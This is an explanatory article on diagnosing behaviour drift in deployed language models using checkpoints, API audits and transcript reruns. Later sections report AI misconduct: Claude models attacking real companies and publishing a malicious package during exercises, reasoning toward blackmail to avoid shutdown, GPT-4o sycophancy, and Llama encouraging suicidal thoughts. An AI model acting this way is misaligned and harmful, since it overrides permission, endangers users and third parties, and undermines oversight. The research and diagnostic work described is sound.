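# Using sibling checkpoints and forked copies to diagnose a deployed model whose behaviour has drifted

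## What a sibling checkpoint is and what comparing it can show

A sibling checkpoint is a saved version of an AI model that shares part of its training history with another version. The idea matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because developers produce many related models on the way to each product and often keep the files. If a deployed model drifts, meaning its behaviour shifts from an earlier reference for any reason, the developer can run one of these related models on the same prompts and compare the answers. What the comparison can reveal about the drift depends on which model the developer picks, since each shares something different with the deployed one.

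### How training leaves checkpoints behind

A language model consists of a fixed program and a very large list of numbers, called its weights. The program uses the weights to turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it produces text by choosing one token after another. Training changes only the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Anyone who has it can run the model as it was at that point, as often as they like, or resume training from there in a different way.

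Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on new data or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with good answers, and training makes those answers more likely. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts probability towards the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

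*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion tokens strengthened mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another stage taught the models to handle long documents. The team then trained three lines from the finished base model: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model is their ancestor, an earlier checkpoint from which each was trained further. The three are siblings, which are models with the same ancestor but different later data, settings or random seed. Other developers order the stages differently. For example, the 8-billion-weight model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went through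 reinforcement learning before DPO.

Siblings take much less time to train than their ancestors. Of the roughly 56 days spent training the 32-billion-weight Think model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 and fine-tuning about nine. Siblings also accumulate without being planned, because Ettinger and colleagues ran each fine-tuning stage several times with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and other settings. A model can also descend from more than one training run, since the team made two parallel runs for the 32-billion-weight base model and then merged models.

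Customers and outside auditors of a drifting model can usually examine far fewer of its sibling checkpoints than its developer can. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models but follows the change stage by stage in only the three whose developers had released the intermediate checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies an unusually full release, with checkpoints from six stages of one model's training. Customers who can reach a commercial model only through an interface have no base model to compare it with. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that comparing such models with one another cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from other differences between them, so it cannot show that fine-tuning caused a fault.

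### Relatives in order of closeness

A little notation makes clear what each comparison holds fixed. Write θ_0 for the ancestor's weights and θ_i for the weights of the i-th model trained from it. Then

θ_i = θ_0 + τ_i

where τ_i is the total change that fine-tuning made, weight by weight. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines τ in this way, as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones, and gives it the name "task vector". If the developer saved a checkpoint after every stage, τ_i splits further into a sum of steps, one for each stage.

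Comparing a model with its ancestor isolates τ_i. Comparing two siblings gives

θ_1 − θ_2 = (θ_0 + τ_1) − (θ_0 + τ_2) = τ_1 − τ_2

and the ancestor drops out. An exact copy, a second instance with the same weights, gives zero, so any difference in behaviour must come from outside the weights. With a second pretraining run the ancestor no longer cancels, and the difference mixes two pretraining histories with two fine-tuning histories.

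The table lists the relatives from nearest to most distant. The seed mentioned in the second row is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as initial weights and data order.

| Relative of the model θ_0 + τ_1 | Its weights | What the comparison holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | θ_0 + τ_1 | All weights | How the model runs, what text it receives, chance in sampling |
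| Sibling with a new fine-tuning seed | θ_0 + τ_1′ | Ancestor, fine-tuning data and settings | Order of examples and other random choices |
| Sibling with different fine-tuning data | θ_0 + τ_2 | Ancestor | Data, and usually random choices too |
| Same data, new pretraining run | θ_0′ + τ_1″ | Data and recipe | Initial weights, order of pretraining data, and all that follows from them |
| Unrelated model | No shared θ_0 | The test prompts | Nearly everything else |

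The steps differ in size. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared per-prompt refusal behaviour in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found a correlation of 0.984 after a new fine-tuning seed, 0.811 after a new pretraining run, and 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed.

Although the model's weights are the sum of θ_0 and τ, its behaviour can't be split into a part due to each. The same τ added to a different ancestor may have a completely different effect. A fault can require both a tendency already present in the ancestor and fine-tuning that brings it out.

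### Three sources of drift and three tasks

Users reach a model's weights through a serving layer, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the sampling settings, the hardware and software, and the routing that decides which model receives a request. Drift can begin in the weights, in the serving layer, or in the context, which is the text that reaches the model. The developer may have replaced the weights, perhaps under an unchanged product name. Someone may have edited the system prompt or moved the model to new chips. Or the context may have changed because conversations have grown longer, the documents are different, or a new group of users is asking new kinds of question. In this last case, the model's recorded behaviour shifts even though the weights and serving layer may be unchanged.

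A developer who suspects drift has three tasks. The first is to detect it, by showing that the deployed model's behaviour differs from the reference by more than chance would explain. The second is to predict how the deployed model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried on it yet. The third is to explain the drift by identifying a cause, meaning something whose removal would have prevented the change.

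A related checkpoint that is useful for one purpose can be useless for another. An exact copy best predicts the deployed model's behaviour because it has the same weights, but it also has the same faults, so it cannot show which part of training caused them. An early checkpoint of the same model predicts the finished model's behaviour poorly, but it can help show when in training a fault appeared. Research tools can also detect a difference without explaining it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method that finds internal features present in one model and absent from another, but notes that the method does not determine whether a feature came from a deliberate training decision or an accident of the data.

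### A fault on 8% of prompts

Suppose a deployed assistant starts to cite documents that do not exist. Its developer checks the answers to 1,000 recent prompts and finds citations of nonexistent documents in 80, or 8%. A test at release, on different prompts, had found them in 1%.

The first explanation to rule out is chance. With 1,000 prompts, a measured rate of 8% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 95% confidence; with 100 prompts, the margin would be about 5.3 points. The developer can check this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should show no difference. A jump from 1% to 8% is far too large to be chance, but the two measurements also used different prompts, which may explain the jump even if the model hasn't changed.

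The developer next loads an exact copy onto a clean serving layer, with known hardware and sampling settings and no product system prompt or routing, and replays the 1,000 prompts with their full conversations. If the copy shows the fault 78 times, the production serving layer is not needed to produce it. The weights may have changed since release, or the prompts may have, because this test uses today's versions of both. Running the copy on the prompts from release distinguishes these explanations. A fault rate of 1% there would mean that the prompts changed and the model did not. A rate of 8% would suggest that the current weights differ from those in the original test, unless the two tests were scored differently. The developer should run the release checkpoint to find out which is true.

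Suppose instead that the copy shows the fault only 10 times. Something in the serving layer then looks necessary for the fault, and the developer can restore the production settings one at a time until it returns. Finding a clear cause there, such as a new line in the system prompt, does not rule out the weights as a contributing cause, because the line may trigger a weakness that another version of the model would not have had. The logs may also have left out part of the context, such as a retrieved web page, in which case the replay was not a fair test.

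If the copy reproduces the fault on both sets of prompts, the next step is to test its ancestors. Suppose the base model shows the fault in 0.5% of answers. This is only weak evidence that fine-tuning caused it, because a base model often continues a question without answering it and so may rarely reach the point of citing anything. The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it answers in the same format as the product. If the rate is 1% there, 1% after preference training and 8% after reinforcement learning, the fault became visible during reinforcement learning, but these rates don't show why. The scoring may have favoured answers with citations, the prompts at that stage may have required them, or reinforcement learning may have amplified a habit from earlier data that was too rare to measure.

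Siblings help narrow down the cause of the fault. If a sibling trained on the same data with a new seed also fails on 8% of prompts, the fault is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. If a sibling with different fine-tuning data fails just as often, the cause is more likely to be something the two models share than the deployed model's particular data. That could include their ancestor, even though the ancestor hardly shows the fault. If that sibling doesn't show the fault, the data become the most likely cause, but one pair of models can't confirm this because their random choices probably differ too. The developer would need to train models with several seeds on each set of data.

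Two models can also fail equally often but on different prompts. If each fails on 80 of 1,000 prompts and their failures are independent, they would share only six or seven. Sharing 60 would suggest that the models have faults in common, although some of the overlap would come from prompts that are hard for every model. Testing an unrelated model helps estimate how much. The overlap matters more than the rate for prediction, because a developer cannot use a sibling that fails on other prompts to predict which users will meet the fault.

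To establish whether a suspected factor caused the fault, the developer has to train again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, calls the basic design a forked-run experiment. The developer starts two or more continuations from one checkpoint, varies a single factor, and compares the resulting models. In the invented case, the developer would fork from the last checkpoint without the fault and vary the suspected data or the scoring rule.

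### Reviewing a model by its changes

Comparing related models borrows an idea from software engineering, where a programmer approving an update reads a "diff", a list of the changed lines, rather than the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the proposal to do the same for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. He also co-wrote the 2024 note, so this history comes partly from a participant.

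Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), gave an early public description of model diffing in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, published on 1 November 2019. The post presents model diffing as a systematic way to compare models and find what differs at the level of high-level concepts, and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow how a model evolves during training. Hubinger warns that the post gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

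Lindsey and colleagues took up the name five years later for a purpose closer to diagnosing drift, which was to review a model by how it has changed from one already deployed. They compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of internal features for both. They justify comparing a model with its own ancestor by citing earlier findings that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal structure intact. If that holds, the list of changes is short enough to be worth reading.

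The analogy with software is still loose. A programmer can read each line of a code diff, and each line is exact, whereas τ for a model with seven billion weights is seven billion numbers, none of which means anything alone. Researchers first have to translate the change into features, and they can get this wrong. Lindsey and colleagues called their results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the features that belonged to only one of the two models. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate an old feature into a new direction, where current tools may mistake it for a new feature. They advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

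## Deployed models whose behaviour changed

Most public evidence of drift comes from people who cannot load the model's weights. They send the same prompts through an API on different dates and compare the answers. They request the model by an identifier, which may refer to a dated snapshot that is meant to stay the same, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", or to whichever version is current.

### March and June 2023

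Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made an early comparison of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023). They tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. The comparison did not establish why the versions behaved differently. Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) that OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the models.

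Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often one version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these figures as the closest published counterpart to its own null test.

This background disagreement can be much higher on other tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used two dated GPT snapshots to score the same 220 items. The top 30% changed by 27.3% between the snapshots, but it also changed by 18.2% when the newer snapshot scored every item twice, so only about nine percentage points can be attributed to the version change.

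### One name on two dates

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger change under a single API name. The study used prompts from SpiralBench, a benchmark in which one model plays a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. A grader scores the chatbot for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. SpiralBench's creator had tested ChatGPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after its release. Kirgis and colleagues tested it again in early October and compared the results on the 14 prompts common to both runs.

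In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the balance had reversed, by a similar ratio according to Kirgis and colleagues, who used grades given by GPT-5. Their human graders also scored helpful behaviour higher in October, but by a smaller ratio (5.05 to 1.95).

GPT-4o, the control, scored about the same on both dates, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is an unlikely explanation. The system behind the ChatGPT-5 name had probably changed. OpenAI documented that name as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently used, so a new snapshot is the obvious candidate, but the study could not confirm one.

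The serving layer could also explain a change in behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o inside ChatGPT, where its harmful-behaviour score was 7.40, compared with 12.70 through the API name that OpenAI offers for evaluating the same chatbot. They list system prompts, safety filters, tools, compressed weights and differences in fine-tuning among the possible reasons.

### Version drift and product drift

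Facchini calls the two possibilities version drift and product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind an identifier but changes how it serves the model, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the identifier or removes it. Other researchers use "version drift" differently, to mean any difference between successive versions of a model.

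Google documented a case of product drift in October 2026, when it began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who kept using the old identifier got the new model.

Facchini found that a dated snapshot, which should keep a model's behaviour fixed, gave different results a year apart. In September 2025 and September 2026, Facchini gave the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 a startup pitch and asked it how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each run used 5,400 calls, and the prompts were byte-for-byte identical between runs. Taken together, nine measured effects of the founder's profile on the investment differed between the two years (p = 0.005). The advantage for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names disappeared.

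This is moderate evidence of drift. None of the nine changes was individually significant under the stricter test, which treated each founder name as one unit and corrected for testing nine effects. A repeat five weeks after the second audit is useful because it shows how much the model's behaviour varies over a short period. The elite advantage was then 0.38, almost the same as in September. Facchini classes the case as version drift but calls that an interpretation, since OpenAI could also have silently replaced the snapshot and the outputs can't show which happened.

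### Was a silent update the only plausible explanation?

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from a larger change. In the experiment, an AI agent chooses among 11 strategies, each a short instruction such as "solve step by step". GPT-4o compares the agent's answer with a standard one. A win raises the chosen strategy's weight (its chance of being chosen again), and a loss lowers it.

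Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks carry over to visual tasks, which the experiment mostly presented as text descriptions. The measure is

γ = ‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖

where w_V is the list of strategy weights after training on visual tasks alone, and w_TV is the list after training on text tasks first and visual tasks second. A value near zero means that the earlier training left almost no trace.

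In May 2026, the mean γ over eight runs was 1.176. Liu repeated the experiment in June with the same GPT-4o snapshot name, and γ was exactly zero in all eight runs. After checking the protocol and the identifier, Liu concluded that a silent model update was the only plausible explanation.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model with fixed weights, in June and August 2026. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. It may still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and expects these changes to cause only minor differences.

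Some of the differences were more than minor. Huang compared 768 matched trials at the same settings. When asked for a low level of reasoning, the model wrote an average of 279 characters of reasoning in June and none by August. With reasoning switched off, its tendency to favour an option based on its position in the list roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. A related measure of how it responded to reversed questions stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care that it had previously answered.

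Huang could not identify which part of the serving layer had changed, and found no announcement of a change. The claim that the weights were fixed relies on Anthropic's documentation, which outsiders cannot check. But if the documentation is right, a model's behaviour can shift markedly while its weights stay the same, so an unannounced weight update is only one possible explanation for Liu's result.

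There are other reasons to doubt it. Liu reached GPT-4o through a proxy, a third-party service that passes requests on, which could itself have changed or failed. On 27 June Liu requested the same snapshot by another route and found the effect again, with a mean γ of 1.254 over five runs. A lasting update at OpenAI should have affected both routes. Liu takes the later result as evidence that the effect is real and not created by the proxy. The result does support that, but it also makes it more likely that the proxy caused the zeros.

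The zeros are odd because the agent picks strategies at random, and two training runs should therefore end with slightly different weights even if the first had no influence on the second. The experiment would give a γ of exactly zero if the weights never moved, for instance because the program could not read GPT-4o's replies. Liu excluded a separate calibration result for GPT-4o, also made up of zeros, as a data artefact. Saved copies of the June replies would show whether these zeros are an artefact too.

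Huang's comparison is stronger because the requests all went through the same command-line client. The client added text to each prompt, and Huang checked that only the dates and version numbers in this text had changed. Two other Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time when prompts were repeated two to four weeks apart, which indicates how little change to expect without drift.

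Reasoning settings may be especially prone to drift. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up on four dates about two weeks apart. Accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 at low reasoning effort and from 0.89 to 0.97 at high effort. The study's remedy is to send both halves of a comparison at the same time, so that a change in the service affects both equally.

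### Testing every version in between

When a provider still offers its older models, researchers can compare them all in the same week, so differences in testing date don't affect the results. Guo (2026) did this in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* with 24 papers under review for ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Five versions of Claude Opus, released between February and September 2026, reviewed the papers between 8 and 15 November. Guo counted a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 as a vote to accept.

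| Claude Opus version | Papers rated 3 or 4 | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 82% | – |
| 4.7 | 46% | −36 points |
| 4.8 | 54% | +8 points |
| 5 | 17% | −37 points |
| 5.5 | 12% | −5 points |

Nearly all of the fall of about 70 points came in two steps, from 4.6 to 4.7 and from 4.8 to 5, which a comparison of only the first and last versions would have missed. No paper moved up in either step. With so few papers, each one accounts for about four points, so the two smaller changes could easily be chance. When Guo reran Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, one paper changed sides for each. A registered test on 183 randomly drawn submissions confirmed that the gap between these two versions is large, at 52 points.

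Guo then checked whether the prompt or the client had caused the gap. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted widened it to 79 points. Replacing the client's long system prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6 from 82% to 57% and left every Opus 5.5 rating unchanged, which narrowed the gap to 43 points. The client's system prompt therefore affected the size of the gap, but the models still disagreed without it.

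Guo also tested where in the review the change arose, by removing the scores and recommendations from critiques written by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and asking each version to rate both sets. Switching from the older critiques to the newer ones lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points on average. A GPT model that rated the same critiques produced the same drop, so the drop does not depend on Claude models judging their own work. After Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, the newer ones listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones.

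Opus 5.5 scored 14 points more generously when it saw only a critique, but 14 points more harshly when it also saw the paper. The most consistent finding is that the newer model writes more damaging critiques. It is unknown what Anthropic did in training to cause this. Readers cannot tell from the version numbers whether Opus 5 was trained further from Opus 4.8 or from a new base model, so the comparison cannot separate a change in fine-tuning from a change of base model.

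### Two diagnoses by developers

Developers can go further because they can restore an old version or change one part of the serving layer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that, according to Kirgis and colleagues, many users found it unusable. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

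Before the release, OpenAI also had the previous version available for comparison, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Tests with a small group of users favoured the update, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, although OpenAI had also edited the system prompt the night before to reduce the flattery. The rollback is weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its account, OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one of these changes left out.

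In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults in the serving layer. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another made some servers insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, a compiler error sometimes corrupted the choice of the next token.

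Anthropic runs the same models on several kinds of hardware, so unaffected instances were available throughout. The stray characters did not appear on other companies' cloud platforms that offered Claude, whereas a fault in the weights should have appeared everywhere. But the uneven pattern at first made the diagnosis harder. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too, so some people saw repeated failures while others saw none. The compiler error could affect one request but not an identical one. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

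Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty server configuration and replaced the calculation that had triggered the compiler error. Because these repairs targeted specific faults in the serving layer, Anthropic's account is stronger evidence of what caused the change in behaviour than a comparison of outputs on two dates.

### What outsiders cannot settle

An outsider without the weights cannot run a model's release version and its current version on the same clean serving layer. Facchini concludes that outputs alone cannot show whether a provider replaced a snapshot or changed how it served the old one. Many providers return a model name with each response. The name is worth recording, but it comes from the provider whose changes are in question. In Facchini's 2026 audits, the returned name always matched the requested one.

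Outsiders also depend on providers to keep old models available. Of the four models Facchini audited in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 could still be called by the same name and route a year later. The providers had retired two of the others, and the third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Once a provider retires a model whose weights it never published, outsiders have only the answers they already collected. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can avoid this problem by keeping the old weights and a record of the settings it used.

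## Rerunning an exact copy from a saved point

A developer who has kept a deployed model's weights can return to a conversation that went wrong and rerun it from any point. This kind of fork (a point at which two copies begin to differ) takes the least compute because it needs no training. If the weights, text and serving layer are the same, the new continuations differ only because the program picks tokens at random.

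### From one transcript to a rate

Suppose the invented assistant from earlier cites a nonexistent document in one logged conversation. The developer cuts the log just before the faulty answer, restores everything the model had received, including the system prompt and any tool outputs, and samples 50 new answers. The developer checks each answer against the same yes-or-no question, such as whether it cites a nonexistent document, and calculates the rate of faulty answers. The developer then changes one element of the context, for example by deleting a system prompt line that asks for sources, and samples another 50. If the rate falls by more than chance would explain, that line contributed to the fault in this conversation.

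The developer needs a rate because even an exact copy cannot reliably predict a single sampled answer. If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.7 this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so one rerun matches the deployed model's answer 58% of the time. Sampling many reruns and always forecasting the more common answer raises the figure to 70%. No method can do better on that prompt without the random numbers used in the original run. The same limit applies to every other relative. A sibling that gives the first answer with probability 0.65 would agree with the deployed model 56% of the time, close to the 58% for a rerun of the deployed model itself.

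Estimating a low rate takes many reruns. If the fault appears in 3 of 50 reruns, the estimated rate is 6%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 16.5%. The usual plus-or-minus formula fails here because its lower limit is below zero. With 50 reruns per version, even an edit that removed the fault completely would be hard to recognise. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small counts, gives p = 0.24 for 3 of 50 against 0 of 50. If twice as many reruns gave 6 of 100 against 0 of 100, p would fall to 0.03.

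### Replaying a security incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies this method to cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a secret on a fictional target. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence they saw, and used another model to grade what they did next.

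Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, although it had written in its reasoning that the company was real. It might not have cared about harming a real company, or might have treated the company as part of the exercise. Three edits helped distinguish between these explanations.

| Edit to the transcript | Reruns that acted on the company's system | Reruns that wrote data, scanned the system or tried to bypass its login |
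|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's message forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while adding evidence that the model lacked permission stopped most of the attacks. This supports the second explanation.

Reruns also showed that one reassuring outcome was probably luck. An internal research model had broken into an outside system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. Replacing the name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%, while a neutral opening raised it to 14%. Inserted text can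 change behaviour whatever it says, so it is fairer to compare the 100% with the 14% than with the 5.5%.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while its reasoning described the internet as simulated. In reruns from just before it committed to this plan, adding signs of a real system raised the share that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. The stated belief therefore explains less of the behaviour than it appears to from the transcript alone. But adding a line that explicitly said the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload route in every rerun, although 22% then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

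Anthropic also ran other models from the same points. On Mythos 5's transcript, Claude Opus 5 held back every time, while Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. On the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. These results are weak evidence of how Opus 5 would behave if it did the exercise from the start, because each transcript already contained another model's decisions.

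### Testing explanations with edited prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the method for ordinary prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them. An AI investigator then proposed causes and tested each behaviour with roughly 10 to 15 edited prompts, sampling 30 new answers for each. A separate model applied the same yes-or-no question throughout, and a judge scored how well the experiments supported the final explanation. Each investigation cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

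In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the output range of a short function for generating random numbers as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

Each investigation produced a written explanation and up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded claims that fell in between, named a vague cause, used an edit that changed several things at once, or had a result that a second attempt could not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma.

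The study gives no accuracy figure for the investigator's explanations. Karvonen and colleagues expected many of them to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they scored predictions only against the measured effects of the edits. The scores measure how well a model can predict those effects from the original conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 73% of the edits that changed behaviour and 74% of those that did not, compared with 50% for guessing. Given one true and one false claim, it would rate the true one higher about 81% of the time. Harder cases would probably lower these scores, since the claims exclude moderate effects and uncommon behaviours.

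Three tools that translate a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) into words or labelled features did not improve the predictions. Their outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. A 397-billion-weight model became more accurate at saying whether a planted hint had determined its answer, going from 59% to 68%, but an 8-billion-weight model did not improve. On the wider set of behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones. When the team trained models to predict the effects directly, a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model trained on the same evidence did.

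A developer with an exact copy should therefore run the edit instead of relying on an explanation. Thinking of something to test may be the easier part. Given only descriptions of four behaviours from earlier research, two Claude models included the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But some causes can't be tested by editing the prompt. One of the four behaviours, answering an English prompt in Russian, came from fine-tuning data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

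### Causes that spread through the text

Deleting a sentence may not remove its content, because the model can write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling the written reasoning of four models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They generated 100 continuations from each sentence. They also counted how many times they had to intervene before an idea stayed away, and measured its effect only in continuations where it never returned:

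importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | content of S absent) ‖ p(outcome | S present) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate.

Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. A reader of a single transcript could easily have taken a line about survival as the motive.

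A poorly made edit can also make a real cause appear to have no effect. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting doubts or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other transcripts had effects close to zero. When they instead sampled replacements from the model itself at that point and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some eliminated blackmail.

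Another of their experiments shows why the cut has to come early enough. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Similarly, deleting a suspect instruction but keeping the turns that followed it would leave much of its influence in place.

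In reruns of Mythos 5's transcript, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it. Anthropic warns that misbehaviour in its reruns may partly be a continuation of what was already in the transcript. Starting the rerun from an earlier point reduces this problem, but the developer then has to recreate more of the conversation.

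### Drift within one conversation

Behaviour can also change during a single conversation while the weights stay fixed. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open models. They recorded each model's average activations when it behaved normally and when it played a wide range of characters, such as a ghost or a pirate. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character.

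Simulated users then held conversations of up to 15 turns with each model. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. This suggests the models were mostly responding to what the user had just written, although that message also depended on the conversation so far. A developer could separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation by keeping the latest message and replacing the earlier turns.

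Distance from the usual character was moderately correlated with harmful answers to the next question (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Lu and colleagues also found causal evidence. When they kept the activations from moving too far along this direction, harmful answers to role-play prompts designed to defeat the models' safeguards fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

Rerunning a copy from successive points can show when such a change happens. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Copies that saw single tool outputs without the rest of the transcript judged 79% of them to be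 evidence of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1%. Asking the copies directly probably widened the gap. But the copies had the same weights as the original, so a fresh copy given a short prompt would have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour hours into the task.

### What a replay cannot restore

A transcript records what the model's tools returned, but it doesn't contain the files, databases and login sessions behind those results. The restored text is enough for the model to produce its first new action. Once the model does something it didn't do originally, the developer needs a saved copy of the environment or has to invent the tool's response. Anthropic had another Claude model write these invented responses and warns that they may have produced unrepresentative behaviour.

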